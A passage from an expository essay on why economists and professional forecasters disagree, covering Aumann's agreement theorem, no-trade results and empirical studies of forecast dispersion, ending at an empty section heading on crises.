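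Differing information explains well why fund managers keep different views, since they profit from what others don't know. It explains less about why academic economists disagree, since they usually earn their reputations by publishing their findings.

Prices can also hide information because of how they move over time. *Information Equilibria in Dynamic Economies with Dispersed Information* (Rondina and Walker, 2009) gives the example of a series in which each figure mixes the latest news with the news from the period before. Someone who knew the earlier news could subtract it and recover the latest. But if the latest news has only half the weight of the earlier news, an observer has to subtract her estimate of the earlier news and then double the result, which also doubles any error in that estimate. Her errors would grow with each new figure. Even the best possible estimate misses three-quarters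 of the variance in the latest news, however long the series becomes. If the weights were reversed, each step would halve the error and she would eventually know the latest news. Rondina and Walker used series in which the earlier news has more weight to construct markets where traders with different private information never fully learn from a price that all of them can see.

### The 2016 argument between Glasner, Rowe and Sumner

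In an October 2016 post on his blog, Uneasy Money, titled *Rational Expectations, or, The Road to Incoherence*, however, the economist David Glasner argued that "expectations can be rational only when everyone has identical expectations". If two people plan their purchases and sales around different future prices, at least one will be disappointed and have to change plans. Glasner added that even the one who was right did not have rational expectations, because the price she expected was not an equilibrium price, one at which everybody's plans fit together.

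The Canadian economist Nick Rowe replied in the comments that his rational expectation could differ from Glasner's if they had different information. Suppose the price level moves up or down each period by an unpredictable amount that averages zero. Someone who knows the current price level should forecast that level for next period, while someone who knows only last period's level should forecast that one instead. Each forecast is the best possible given what that person knows. Rowe thought Glasner was describing perfect foresight, which is the same as rational expectations only under full information. He cited Lucas's model as a case in which people are rational but lack full information.

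Two people's information can be entirely true and still support different conclusions, because each person has only some of the facts. Gul's two gamblers both heard the truth about the die, and the price really is high in Lucas's northern market and low in the southern one. Glasner was therefore mistaken when he answered that "My information and your information cannot be true simultaneously".

He had a better argument against the charge that he assumed perfect foresight. He allowed that everyone's expectations could be wrong, and required only that they could all be true together in some possible state of the world. Farah's and Georg's expectations fail this test, since inflation can't be both 2.5% and 3.5%.

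Scott Sumner took up the argument on Econlib in November and also pointed to Lucas's model, in which people see different local prices and so form different expectations about national demand. He disputed Glasner's statement that expectations which are not realised were not rational. Someone who expects a roulette ball to miss the two green pockets will be wrong 2 times in 38, but the expectation is still reasonable. Similarly, it may have been rational in 2006 to forecast that house prices would not crash, a forecast that proved right in many countries and wrong in Ireland and the United States.

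In *Making Sense of Rational Expectations*, Glasner agreed that expectations need not all be identical, and wrote of his statement about unrealised expectations, "What I said was wrong." He replaced it with a narrower claim, that divergent expectations are not rational if they *could not* all have been realised. He also accepted that "rational expectations" can mean making the best use of whatever one knows, which he called the weak, common-sense version.

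But he held that the term means more than this in formal models, where everyone's expectations must match what the model predicts from the available information. In his view, the special assumptions that let expectations differ are as restrictive as assuming they are all the same. He thought Lucas's model was a clever attempt that failed because it could produce only one period of departure from equilibrium.

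Rowe and Sumner were right that rational people can disagree. Farah's 2.5% is the average of the inflation rates she considers possible, and Bayes' rule gives her no reason to move to Georg's figure until she learns something about his survey. Glasner's remaining objection is about what counts as equilibrium. He required that everyone's plans could succeed together, whereas Rowe, like the game theorists he mentioned, required only that each person do the best they can with what they know. The objection matters when modelling an economy in which firms act on incompatible plans, because the model has to include what happens when those plans fail, but it doesn't show that either of two disagreeing forecasters is irrational.

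### The model that everyone shares

One of Sumner's readers suggested that "model-consistent" would be a better name than "rational" for these expectations, and Sumner agreed. The name fits because explaining disagreement by differing information relies on models in which everyone knows how the economy works, even if they don't know what is happening in it.

Lucas's traders don't know how much money the government has added, but they know the true probability of each amount and how producers are distributed between the markets. Lucas states in a footnote that traders use the correct distribution to form their expectations. Without that assumption, the northern producers in the example could not have arrived at 2/3. Woodford's firms misperceive spending, but they know how large their errors tend to be and how the economy changes from one period to the next. Whenever Mankiw and Reis's firms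 update, they learn the state of the economy and use the right equations to work out the best prices. Rondina and Walker include the market's pricing equation in what traders know, under the heading "information from the model", and point out that a trader who ignored it would make consistently larger errors.

Farah and Georg agree about how the economy works in this sense too, since each knows how noisy both surveys are and knows that the other started at 2%. If they had both read Georg's survey but trusted it to different degrees, as Ana and Ben did with the minimum-wage study, differing information would not explain the gap between their forecasts. Rational expectations rules this case out, because at most one of them can be right about how noisy the survey is.

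Many disputes between economists are about how the economy works, which everybody in these models already knows. The Chicago panellists who disagreed about tariffs had all seen the same price figures, and several of their comments were about what tariffs do to prices and how the Federal Reserve would respond. Arguments about the effect of government spending or minimum wages are of the same kind.

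A defender of the information reply can treat the right model as one more unknown, as in the table of Elena's beliefs about government spending. Two economists might then favour different models because they had seen different evidence. But for differing evidence alone to explain their disagreement, they would have to start with the same probability for each model and agree on how likely each finding is under each model. They would also need evidence they had not shared, and most of the evidence about the effects of government spending is in published studies that both can read.

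## Why private information does not survive an open exchange of opinions

Once Farah and Georg tell each other their forecasts of 2.5% and 3.5%, they stop disagreeing. Each knows that the other averaged the starting point of 2% with a survey's figure. Georg's forecast is therefore halfway between 2% and his survey's figure, so Farah can work out that his survey found 5%. Georg works out in the same way that Farah's survey found 3%. Both now have three equally reliable figures (2%, 3% and 5%), and both forecast the average, 3.33%.

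Neither of them had to show the other a survey. They also didn't settle on the midpoint of their forecasts, 3%, because both forecasts already included their shared starting point of 2%, and averaging them would have counted it twice.

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that private information can't sustain an open disagreement in far more general cases than this one.

### Aumann's theorem

In Aumann's model, one of several possible states is the true one. Each person's information divides the states into groups called *cells*, which together make up that person's *information partition*. Each person learns only which of their cells contains the true state.

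Suppose there are four equally likely states, numbered 1 to 4, and the claim is true in states 1 and 4. Hana can tell only whether the state is in {1,2} or {3,4}, and Ivo can tell only whether it is in {1,2,3} or {4}. If the true state is 1, Hana knows that it is 1 or 2 and gives the claim a probability of 1/2. Ivo knows that it is 1, 2 or 3 and gives it 1/3.

Something is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Aumann devised a test for this that takes only a few steps. It starts with the true state and adds every state that Hana can't tell apart from it. It then adds every state that Ivo can't tell apart from any of those, and alternates between the two until the list stops growing. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every state on the final list. In the example, Hana adds state 2, Ivo adds state 3, and Hana, who can't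 tell 3 from 4, adds state 4. The list now contains every state, so Hana and Ivo have no common knowledge beyond the set-up.

The theorem is that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for a claim are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. The proof has five steps:

1. Call the final list C. It consists of whole cells of Hana's partition, because whenever a state is on the list, so is every state she can't tell apart from it. For the same reason it consists of whole cells of Ivo's.
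2. If it is common knowledge that Hana's posterior is q, then her posterior is q in every one of her cells in C.
3. Her posterior in a cell is the probability that the claim is true and the state is in that cell, divided by the probability of the cell. So the first of these probabilities is q times the second.
4. Adding up over all her cells in C, the probability that the claim is true and the state is in C equals q times the probability of C.
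5. If Ivo's posterior is r, the same steps show that this probability equals r times the probability of C. So q = r.

Aumann published the result "with some diffidence" because the mathematics is trivial once the definitions are in place. But Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) recall in *Rational Dialogues* that when they came across the paper in 1977, neither they nor their adviser, Kenneth Arrow, could believe the result.

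*Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) gives a more intuitive version of the proof. If Hana forgot everything except that the true state is in C, she would still say q, because she would know that whatever she had learned had led her to q. Ivo, knowing only the same thing, would still say r. But they would then have the same prior and the same information, so if both are rational, they must agree.

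The proof assumes that each person knows the other's partition, but not which cell the other is in. Aumann argued that this assumption does not make the result less general, because the description of each state can include who learns what.

### Why knowing each other's opinions is not enough

Hana and Ivo disagree in state 1 even though their opinions are *mutual knowledge*, meaning that both of them know both opinions. Hana knows that the state is 1 or 2, and Ivo would say 1/3 in either. Ivo knows that Hana would say 1/2 whichever cell she was in.

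But Ivo can't rule out state 3. In state 3 Hana would think the state might be 4, where Ivo would be certain of the claim. So Ivo doesn't know that Hana knows his opinion, and the opinions are not common knowledge.

Now suppose that Ivo says "1/3" aloud. Hana learns nothing about the state, because she already knew his opinion. But Ivo now knows that she has ruled out state 4. If the true state were 3, she would now know it and give the claim a probability of zero. When she says "1/2" again, Ivo rules out state 3 and moves to 1/2, so they agree.

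### Agreement by taking turns

In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved that if two people have the same prior and their information partitions have finitely many cells, they will reach the same probability for an event after a finite number of steps of telling each other their current probabilities.

Liang (2022) gives a longer example in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*. It is easiest to follow if the two people speak in turn. There are nine equally likely states, and the claim is true in states 3 and 4. Hana's cells are now {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9}, and Ivo's are {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9}. The true state is 1.

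| Speaker | Probability announced | States ruled out | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9 | In {7,8,9} she would have said 0 |
| Ivo | 1/2 | 5 and 6 | With 7 and 8 gone, in {5,6,7,8} he would have said 0 |
| Hana | 1/3 | 4 | With 5 and 6 gone, in {4,5,6} she would have said 1 |
| Ivo | 1/3 | None | Only 1, 2 and 3 are left, and he would say 1/3 in each |

Neither Hana nor Ivo learns anything new about the state from her first announcement or his reply, since she already knew that it was no higher than 3 and he knew that it was no higher than 4. Only Hana's second announcement, which repeats her first, changes anyone's mind. Because she keeps the same opinion after hearing Ivo's, he learns that the state is not in {4,5,6}.

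The disagreement can last much longer than this. For any number of steps, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis could construct a case in which both people repeat the same conflicting probabilities until the last step and then agree.

People who reach agreement by exchanging opinions may know less than they would if they had shared their evidence. An online review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* gives the example of two people who each roll a fair die in private. Whatever they roll, each thinks there is a 1/6 chance that the numbers match. They can repeat this to each other forever and learn nothing, but if they share their numbers, they will know at once. Such cases are rare because they depend on different evidence leading to exactly the same probability. If the dice are slightly uneven, each number gives a slightly different probability of a match, so people who state that probability precisely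 reveal what they rolled.

Agreement does not have to bring people closer to the truth either. Bonanno and Nehring (1997), in a survey of the work that followed Aumann, describe two scientists who run different experiments to test a claim that is in fact false. Both start out thinking it is 75% likely to be true. After the experiments, one puts the probability at 86% and the other at 71%, and by exchanging estimates they settle on 78%.

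### Why the same reasoning stops people betting

People who disagree could bet on it, and markets make that easy. In *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, Milgrom and Stokey (1982) asked whether a grain trader should speculate on a private report about the crop. They assumed that traders had already made every mutually beneficial trade, such as farmers insuring themselves against a bad harvest, that nobody enjoys risk, and that traders agree on how to interpret any report. They proved that private reports then give traders no reason to trade. If it were common knowledge that everyone would accept a trade, nobody would expect to gain from it, and traders who dislike risk would not make it.

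The traders have no reason left to trade except to bet against each other, so one trader's gain is another's loss. Each should therefore take the other side's willingness to bet as bad news. The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's joke about refusing to join any club that would have him as a member.

Milgrom and Stokey illustrate this with a bet between two traders, here called Jonas and Kemi. Suppose the bet is on the price of grain, and that a crop report can take five forms. Both traders start with these probabilities:

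| Report | Price rises | Price falls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

Jonas can tell only whether the report is in {1,2}, {3,4} or {5}, and Kemi can tell only whether it is in {1}, {2,3} or {4,5}. They consider a bet in which Kemi pays Jonas a dollar if the price rises and Jonas pays Kemi a dollar if it falls. The report is 3. Jonas knows that it is 3 or 4 and thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the price will rise. Kemi knows that it is 2 or 3 and thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the price will fall. If neither thinks any further, both accept the bet.

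If they do think further, they won't make the bet. Kemi would refuse if she saw report 1, since a rise would then be 80% likely. So if Jonas were in {1,2} and Kemi accepted, he would know that the report was 2, which favors a fall, and he would refuse. By the same reasoning, Jonas would refuse if he saw report 5, so Kemi would refuse if she were in {4,5}. Jonas can therefore infer that if he is in {3,4} and Kemi accepts, the report must be 3, where a rise and a fall are equally likely. The bet is then worth nothing to him, and if he dislikes risk at all, he will refuse.

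Lehrer and Samet (2011), in *Agreeing to agree*, describe how a series of offers to bet brings out private information. Each time two people say they are willing to bet, they reveal something about their information, and both reconsider, until one of them refuses.

The theorem holds even if the traders have different priors, because any difference in their opinions about the price itself will already have led them to trade. They need only agree on how likely each report is if the price is going to rise and if it is going to fall. Milgrom and Stokey call such beliefs "concordant". Without that agreement, both sides can expect to gain from a trade. Morris (2009), in *Trade and Information*, gives the example of a forecaster who predicts which of two equally likely events will happen. She thinks her information is right 3/4 of the time, while the man she bets with thinks it is right 2/3 of the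 time. He pays her $24 if she is right and receives $60 if she is wrong. She expects to gain $3 and he expects to gain $4, although each knows what the other thinks.

Two possible explanations for the heavy trading in real financial markets don't rely on private information alone. Some trade comes from people who are saving for retirement or need cash, but Morris thinks the volume is too large to explain without differences in belief. He concludes that models of financial markets should drop the common prior. In Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow’s Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021), Glasner objected to a different assumption, that every trader can already calculate the equilibrium price. He argued that this assumption means the theory doesn't need to explain how prices form. Heavy trading might then mean that traders can't make that calculation, even if they share a prior.

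### How long the conversation has to be

In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proved that two agents with the same prior can very probably bring their estimates within ε of each other by exchanging a number of bits proportional to 1/ε², however much each of them knows. The conversation therefore need not take longer than a career.

A simplified argument shows why the amount of knowledge doesn't matter. Suppose two people are estimating a quantity between 0 and 1 and announce their estimates in rounds. Once each has heard the other, both could adopt the midpoint. If the estimates differ by d, the midpoint's squared error is d²/4 less than the average of their two squared errors, and a perfect reasoner will on average do at least as well as the midpoint. So every round in which the estimates typically differ by 0.1 or more cuts the expected squared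 error by at least 0.0025. That error starts at no more than 0.25 and can't fall below zero, so there can be at most 100 such rounds.

Two economists could easily find time for a hundred exchanges, but no human could do the calculations needed between rounds. Aaronson also found a way for agents with limited computing power to imitate this conversation, but the time it takes grows exponentially with 1/ε⁶, which is a million when ε = 0.1.

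### What the theorem takes for granted

Economists' opinions are never common knowledge in the strict sense. One economist reads a colleague's paper in March, another reads it in June, and neither is sure whether the colleague has seen their reply. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* adds that making everyone's honest probabilities common knowledge may be as hard as sharing the data.

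This objection matters less than it seems. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) extends the result of Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis to messages that arrive after uncertain delays. Common knowledge in the traditional sense never arises, but the two people still eventually agree. Cowen and Hanson point out that small doubts justify only small differences. Suppose that, after hearing Georg's forecast, Farah thinks there is a 10% chance that he made it up. She would forecast 2.5% if she knew he had and 3.33% if she knew he had not, so she should forecast 3.25%.

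The philosopher Harvey Lederman raises a more serious problem in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*. He identifies four assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but his statement of the theorem leaves out. The two people must have common knowledge that

- a particular prior is the one they share
- each of them updates it by Bayes' rule
- anyone who knows something knows that they know it
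- each of them updates only on things that are true.

Lederman shows that weakening any one of these assumptions in a natural way allows people with the same prior to have common knowledge of different posteriors.

An invented case shows how this can happen with the last assumption. Hana and Ivo both start out thinking there is a 50% chance of an interest-rate cut next month. Hana reads a newsletter that predicts a cut every month, and she takes its predictions as fact. Ivo knows this about her. Hana is now certain of a cut and Ivo stays at 50%. Both can know this, know that the other knows it, and so on without end. Ivo learns nothing from Hana's certainty, because she would be certain whether or not a cut was coming, and Hana thinks he just hasn't heard the news.

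Lederman's result means that a well-known disagreement alone does not show that the parties have different priors. But it gives little support to the idea that perfect reasoners disagree because of private information. Hana mistakenly treats an unreliable source as reliable, and if she reasoned perfectly, she would stop doing so once Ivo showed her the newsletter's record.

Joseph Halpern and Willemien Kets argue that people with a common prior can also agree to disagree if they interpret the same words differently. Suppose a central bank announces that the labor market is "tight". One economist takes this to mean that unemployment is low, and another that employers have many vacancies. The two will then update on different information. Economists can often deal with this by asking what a word means, as when Autor gave a figure for "substantial". Differences in interpretation are less likely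 to explain disputes in which both sides use the same measure, such as the percentage change in teenage employment.

### Evidence that is hard to put into words

Some evidence is hard to pass on. A central banker who has spent thirty years talking to companies may sense that a recession is coming but be unable to say why. Cowen and Hanson argue that she doesn't need to. In their example, John and Mary both see a car speed away. He thinks it was an old tan Ford, and she thinks it was a newer brown Chevy. They can agree by exchanging opinions about the car, without describing what they saw, because each opinion summarizes the evidence behind it. If Mary has better eyesight, both should give more weight to her opinion.

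To use someone's opinion as evidence, however, you need to know how much evidence is behind it. Aumann gives the example of two people estimating the chance that a coin will land heads, who both start out thinking that every degree of bias is equally likely. If one tosses it once and gets heads, her probability becomes 2/3. If the other tosses it once and gets tails, his becomes 1/3. When they exchange probabilities, both move to 1/2. But someone who had tossed the coin four times and got three heads would also be at 2/3. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, each may reasonably give more weight to their own. They would then have to keep exchanging and revising their probabilities until they agreed, using their prior about how many tosses each was likely to have.

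Perfect reasoners could infer each other's private information from their stated opinions, but people generally can't. The online review describes the usual result as "So your credence is now 70%, which implies … umm … I got nothing". This makes it more plausible that a central banker's colleagues will fail to learn from her hunch. But they would fail because they can't do the reasoning, or because they trust her hunches less than she does, which is a disagreement about a likelihood ratio.

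### Whether disagreement is dishonest

Cowen and Hanson tentatively argue that typical disagreements are not honest, meaning that people break the standards of rationality they expect of others. In their view, the best explanation for most disagreement is that people have priors that favor themselves, so that each assumes he or she reasons better than others do. People disapprove of this in others but, through self-deception, don't notice it in themselves. Cowen and Hanson cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, and another in which almost half the sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field.

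They also propose a test. If John says that the car is six years old and Mary then says three, she should not be able to predict whether his next answer will be above or below three. If she could, he would be failing to use what she had told him. In practice, she can usually predict that he will say more than three. Farah and Georg pass the test, because once Farah has heard Georg's forecast and announced 3.33%, her best prediction of his next forecast is also 3.33%.

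One reply is that a record of a conversation can't prove that anyone is irrational. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 2023 that any finite exchange of probabilities could be the start of a conversation between perfect reasoners with the same prior, provided that whenever one of them is certain, the other agrees immediately. For example, an expert could keep saying 3/4 while a student keeps saying 1/4, until the student gives in. This is a good defence of any single disagreement, but it works less well for disagreement in general, because their proof chooses the prior to fit the conversation. With any one prior, long stand-offs have to be balanced by other cases in which people change their minds, so a perfect reasoner can't predictably stick to their view in dispute after dispute.

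Another reply is that honest people may distrust each other. The forum post *Disagreement Comes From the Dark World* points out that if one person wrongly believes the other is a scammer, their opinions won't converge, even if both are honest. Economists don't usually suspect their colleagues of lying about their results, but they may suspect them of choosing methods that suit their politics. Aumann suggested something similar in his original paper. He noted that some people respect each other's opinions but still disagree heartily, and that each may think the other has systematic biases like those Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had documented. Both can honestly believe this, though it leaves open why each thinks the other is more biased.

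People who state different opinions may also be answering a different question from the one Cowen and Hanson have in mind. An economist on the Clark Center's panel may report what her own reading of the evidence suggests, before taking into account that equally able colleagues disagree. This is reasonable, since a poll would be of little use if everyone answered with their guess at the average. If panelists report their own readings, their answers exaggerate how far their considered beliefs differ, even though nobody is being dishonest.

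### Economists who read each other's papers

Economists exchange much more than the theorem requires, since they publish their data and methods as well as their conclusions. Suppose two labor economists have read each other's work on minimum wages for twenty years. If they were perfect reasoners who shared a prior and trusted each other, they could disagree only while one had evidence that the other could not infer. Each time one read the other's latest paper and didn't change her mind, she would reveal something about her evidence, as Hana did when she repeated 1/3. They should have agreed long ago.

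Private information still explains some disagreements well. It can explain why forecasters differ before they see each other's forecasts, or why a university economist disagrees with a bank economist who has confidential data and never states a view. It can also explain why an economist holds an unusual opinion for a few months before she publishes the study behind it.

Private information could explain longer disagreements only if economists were worse at learning from each other than perfect reasoners would be. That is realistic, since nobody reads everything, but it still doesn't make private information a sufficient explanation. Cowen and Hanson describe a result of Hanson's about people who can't do all of a perfect reasoner's calculations but want to get as close as they can. If two such people make a few simple calculations and still knowingly disagree about a fact, they must also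 be willing to disagree about a question whose answer is the same in every possible state, such as an arithmetic problem. No private observation could help to settle that question. If two labor economists who disagree are of this kind, at least part of their disagreement is about how to reason from the evidence, and that part would remain even if each could see everything the other had seen.

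## What economic forecasters' disagreement shows about information

Economists' forecasts of next year's inflation can be checked against the official figure when it appears, whereas a disagreement about the effect of a minimum wage may never be settled. Banks, consulting firms, trade associations and universities publish such forecasts every month or quarter, and economists have used them to test whether differing information can explain why experts disagree.

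Forecasters are a good test of the role of private information because they share so much other information. They rely heavily on official statistics, and some surveys supply these. The form for the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, prints the latest official figures beside the boxes for the answers (Adam, Kuang and Xie, *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, 2025). Several other surveys publish each forecast under the name of the institution that made it, so forecasters can read each other's. Forecasters also have more reason than academics to keep some information private, because many of them sell advice. If private information matters to disagreement among economists, it should matter here.

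### What each explanation predicts

Economists measure disagreement among forecasters by *dispersion*, the spread of their forecasts, usually calculated as a standard deviation. Dispersion in surveys is well above zero, but full-information rational expectations predicts none unless forecasters weigh errors differently. Differences in forecasters' information can produce dispersion, but only in some places.

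Growth and inflation tend to return to a normal level after a shock. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of any departure from normal survives each month, and that two forecasters agree on the normal growth rate but have different information and disagree by one percentage point about current growth. Their forecasts should differ by 0.95 points for next month, by 0.95²⁴, or 0.29, points for two years ahead, and by less than 0.05 points for five years ahead. Knowing more about the present therefore hardly helps to predict the distant future, so the two forecasters should nearly agree about it.

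Forecasters who disagree about the normal level should show the opposite pattern. Their forecasts will differ most when the outcome is far away and they have little other information, and will converge as the data come in.

| Why forecasters differ | Forecasts for years ahead | Forecasts just before the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| They don't: same information, prior and model | No dispersion | No dispersion |
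| Different information about the present | Little dispersion | Little, once official figures reveal most of the outcome |
| Different beliefs about what is normal | Most dispersion | Little |

### Disagreement about the distant future

Patton and Timmermann (2010), in *Why do forecasters disagree?*, used these patterns to separate the explanations. They took forecasts from Consensus Economics, a firm that surveys private-sector forecasters every month, for US output growth and inflation in each year from 1991 to 2008. On average, 26 forecasters took part. They forecast each year's figure 24 times, beginning two years before the year ended. Average dispersion, in percentage points, fell as the end of the year approached:

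| Months before the end of the year | Output growth | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 12 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Forecasters disagreed most at long horizons, where news about the present should matter least. The same forecasters also tended to make the highest forecasts year after year. If a forecaster's rank depended only on the news she happened to have that year, a forecaster in the top third one year would have about a one in three chance of being there the next. For forecasts more than a year ahead, the chance was 66% for output growth and 70% for inflation. The forecasts also did not converge over the 18 years.

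Patton and Timmermann then simulated forecasters who each see the current economy with some private error, work out the best forecast, and pull it towards a personal belief about the long-run average. They estimated how much private error and how much difference in long-run beliefs best reproduced the real dispersion of forecasts. For output growth, the best fit had no private error. Without differences in long-run beliefs, the simulation could match the dispersion only at the shortest horizons.

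This is good evidence that long-run beliefs differ, but weaker evidence that private information doesn't matter. The estimates of private error were very imprecise, particularly for inflation, where the estimate was 0.49 with a standard error above 14. The data could hardly have ruled out private information about inflation, whatever its true importance. Long-run beliefs may differ because forecasters use different statistical models, or because they disagree about when the economy last changed and so average over different past periods. Patton and Timmermann had too few years of data to tell these explanations apart.

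Patton and Timmermann's simulation also failed in a way that neither explanation predicts. A month before the end of the year, when most of the year's price data are out, the spread of inflation forecasts was almost as large as the typical error of the average forecast. For output growth, it was only about a quarter as large. They called the excess spread in inflation forecasts a puzzle, because it would be hard to explain in any model where forecasters use information efficiently and care equally about overestimates and underestimates.

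### Reading the same news differently

Forecasters who have all the same figures may still disagree about what they mean. Kajal Lahiri and Xuguang Sheng separated this source of disagreement from differences in priors in a 2008 study, which Conrad and Lahiri summarize. In the 2008 model, each forecaster starts with a prior, sees the same public news as everyone else, and updates by Bayes' rule. Forecasters can then disagree because their priors differ, because they give their priors different weights, or because they interpret the news differently.

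An invented example shows why the forecast horizon matters. Nadia's prior is that inflation this year will be 2%, and Omar's is that it will be 3%. New price figures come out, which Nadia thinks point to 4% and Omar thinks point to 5%. Eighteen months before the end of the year, both put 90% of the weight on their priors, so Nadia forecasts 2.2% and Omar 3.2%. Two months before the end of the year, both put 90% of the weight on the news, so they forecast 3.8% and 4.8%. The gap is one point both times, but 90% of it comes from their priors at eighteen months and 90% from how they read the figures at two months.

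Lahiri and Sheng found that differences in priors were the main source of disagreement in the Consensus Economics forecasts at long horizons, while differences in interpretation mattered more at short ones. Neither is a difference in information. Their results could also help explain the excess dispersion in short-term inflation forecasts, though it is harder to understand why forecasters would interpret information differently when only a month or two of prices remain unknown.

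Conrad and Lahiri add evidence from a survey of German banks and insurers run by the ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim. They calculated how much each forecaster's predictions of eurozone inflation for 2016 to 2020 changed over time and how much forecasters differed from each other. At the longest horizon, three years ahead, individuals changed their forecasts least and differed from each other most. So forecasters seem to have fairly settled but different views of where inflation will end up.

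### Can private information explain long-run disagreement after all?

The argument from long horizons assumes that everyone knows the normal level unless they have different priors. But the normal level may change, and forecasters then have to estimate it from noisy information. *Fundamental Disagreement* (Andrade, Crump and colleagues, 2013) shows that this is enough to produce long-run disagreement even among forecasters who share the true model of the economy.

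Andrade and colleagues studied the Blue Chip Financial Forecasts survey from 1986 to 2013, in which about 50 institutions forecast output growth, inflation and the federal funds rate, the interest rate that the Federal Reserve targets. The longest forecasts were for six to eleven years ahead. The researchers measured disagreement as the gap between the average of the ten highest forecasts and the average of the ten lowest. Forecasters disagreed at every horizon. Compared with forecasts for the next quarter, disagreement about the distant future was smaller for output growth, about the same for inflation, and larger for the federal funds rate, even though everybody can look up the current rate.

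In their model, forecasters either see the economy with private errors or update only occasionally, as in the noisy and sticky information theories. They must also separate lasting changes from temporary ones, and they know how growth, inflation and interest rates affect each other. Someone who overestimates the economy's long-run growth, for example, will expect a higher interest rate years from now, even if she knows today's rate exactly. With these additions, both versions reproduced the different patterns of disagreement about the three variables.

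Differing information can therefore explain why dispersion doesn't disappear at long horizons, which weakens Patton and Timmermann's main argument. It explains other features less well, and neither version could reproduce how much disagreement about the medium and long term varied over the years. Andrade and colleagues also couldn't check whether the same institutions stayed at the top and bottom, because the Blue Chip survey doesn't publish individual long-run forecasts. That persistence is the part of Patton and Timmermann's evidence that looks most like a difference in priors. In a model where everyone's information is equally good, optimists are forecasters whose recent errors have been on the high side, so their optimism should eventually fade.

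### Forecasters who can see each other's forecasts

Sticky information theory predicts that forecasters who update at the same time will agree. Philippe Andrade and Hervé Le Bihan tested this in 2013 with the European Central Bank's quarterly survey. Only 60% to 70% of forecasters changed their forecasts in a typical quarter, so they did update irregularly, but those who updated still disagreed. Andrade and Le Bihan therefore combined the two theories in a model where forecasters update occasionally and observe the economy with private errors when they do.

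In *Heterogeneity, Inattention, and Bayesian Updates*, Giacomini, Skreta and Turen (2020) also study what happens when forecasters can learn from each other. Their data come from Bloomberg, a financial data provider that lets forecasters post a forecast of annual US inflation and change it at any time. Bloomberg's terminals show every institution's name, current forecast and date of last change, along with an average that updates as the forecasts change. This is close to the exchange of opinions that, by Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's theorem, should lead people with the same prior to agree.

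*Models, Inattention and Bayesian Updates* (Giacomini, Skreta and Turén, 2018), an earlier version of the study, describes the sample. About 75 forecasters took part, 60% from financial institutions and 26% from economic consulting firms. The sample covers inflation in each year from 2007 to 2014, and forecasts for most years start 18 months before the year ended. Bloomberg didn't pay or rank participants for accuracy, but it showed their names next to their forecasts, so a bad forecast could be embarrassing.

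In a typical month, 40% to 50% of forecasters changed their forecast. At least that many were paying attention, since some may have looked at the news and kept their number. Those who had just changed their forecast were more accurate on average than those who hadn't. Giacomini and colleagues also tested whether the errors in each group's average forecast could be predicted from the forecast itself, which shouldn't be possible if the forecast is rational. The average forecast failed this test at three of the 18 horizons for those who had just changed their forecast and at ten for those who hadn't. These tests are rough because there were only eight years of data for each horizon.

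Some of the disagreement comes from inattention. But forecasters who had just updated their forecasts still disagreed at every horizon, including the last months of the year, when they could see the year's published prices and everyone else's forecasts.

To explain this, Giacomini and colleagues assumed that each forecaster begins with a different forecast, produced by her own model. Each month, the same share of simulated forecasters update as did so in reality. When they do, they use Bayes' rule on the latest consumer price figures:

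new forecast = (1 − w) × old forecast + w × what the figures imply

The weight w is the same for everyone and rises as the end of the year approaches, because the figures then cover more of the year. Each forecaster interprets the figures with the same model that produced their first forecast, so forecasters can disagree without private information.

This reproduced both the dispersion and the accuracy of the average forecast well, except in 2008 and 2009. Giacomini and colleagues then changed one assumption at a time, and also tried the leading alternative theories. They measured how far each version's predictions of dispersion were from the real figures. In years outside the crisis, every alternative below did worse than their own version:

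| Alternative | Increase in total error |
|---|---|
| Everyone has the same model | 347% |
| Everyone updates every month | 89% |
| Sticky information | 582% |
| Noisy information | 117% |
| Andrade and Le Bihan's combination | 62% |

They also tried a version in which forecasters learn from the average forecast instead of the price figures. Across all years, its error was 72% larger for dispersion and 52% larger for accuracy, so it seems forecasters mostly didn't copy each other.

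Forecasters' disagreement is hard to explain by treating them as perfect reasoners with different information. If the other forecasters have only public data, a forecaster is right to ignore their numbers, but then private information can't be the reason they disagree. If the others do have private information, their numbers are evidence about it, and a perfect reasoner with the same prior would move towards them. To keep this explanation, one has to suppose that published forecasts don't reveal what forecasters really think.

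The estimates also suggest that forecasters were too confident. In normal years, they treated their initial forecasts as having a precision of 322, or a standard deviation of about 0.06 percentage points. Yet the estimated standard deviation of the initial forecasts across forecasters was 0.67 points. Forecasters who differ this much from equally professional colleagues have little reason to think their own first guess is accurate to within a tenth of a point. Applying Bayes' rule from that starting point is consistent, but most people would not call it reasonable.

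Giacomini and colleagues use "model" for anything that stays constant in a forecaster over the 18 months, including judgment, pessimism, career incentives and a lasting difference in private information. They find that this constant part is large, but they don't identify what it consists of. When they replaced the Bayesian weights with weights based on how accurate the price signal turned out to be, predictions of accuracy improved by 44% in normal years, but predictions of dispersion got 12% worse. So the evidence that forecasters follow Bayes' rule is good but not decisive.

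### What happens in a crisis

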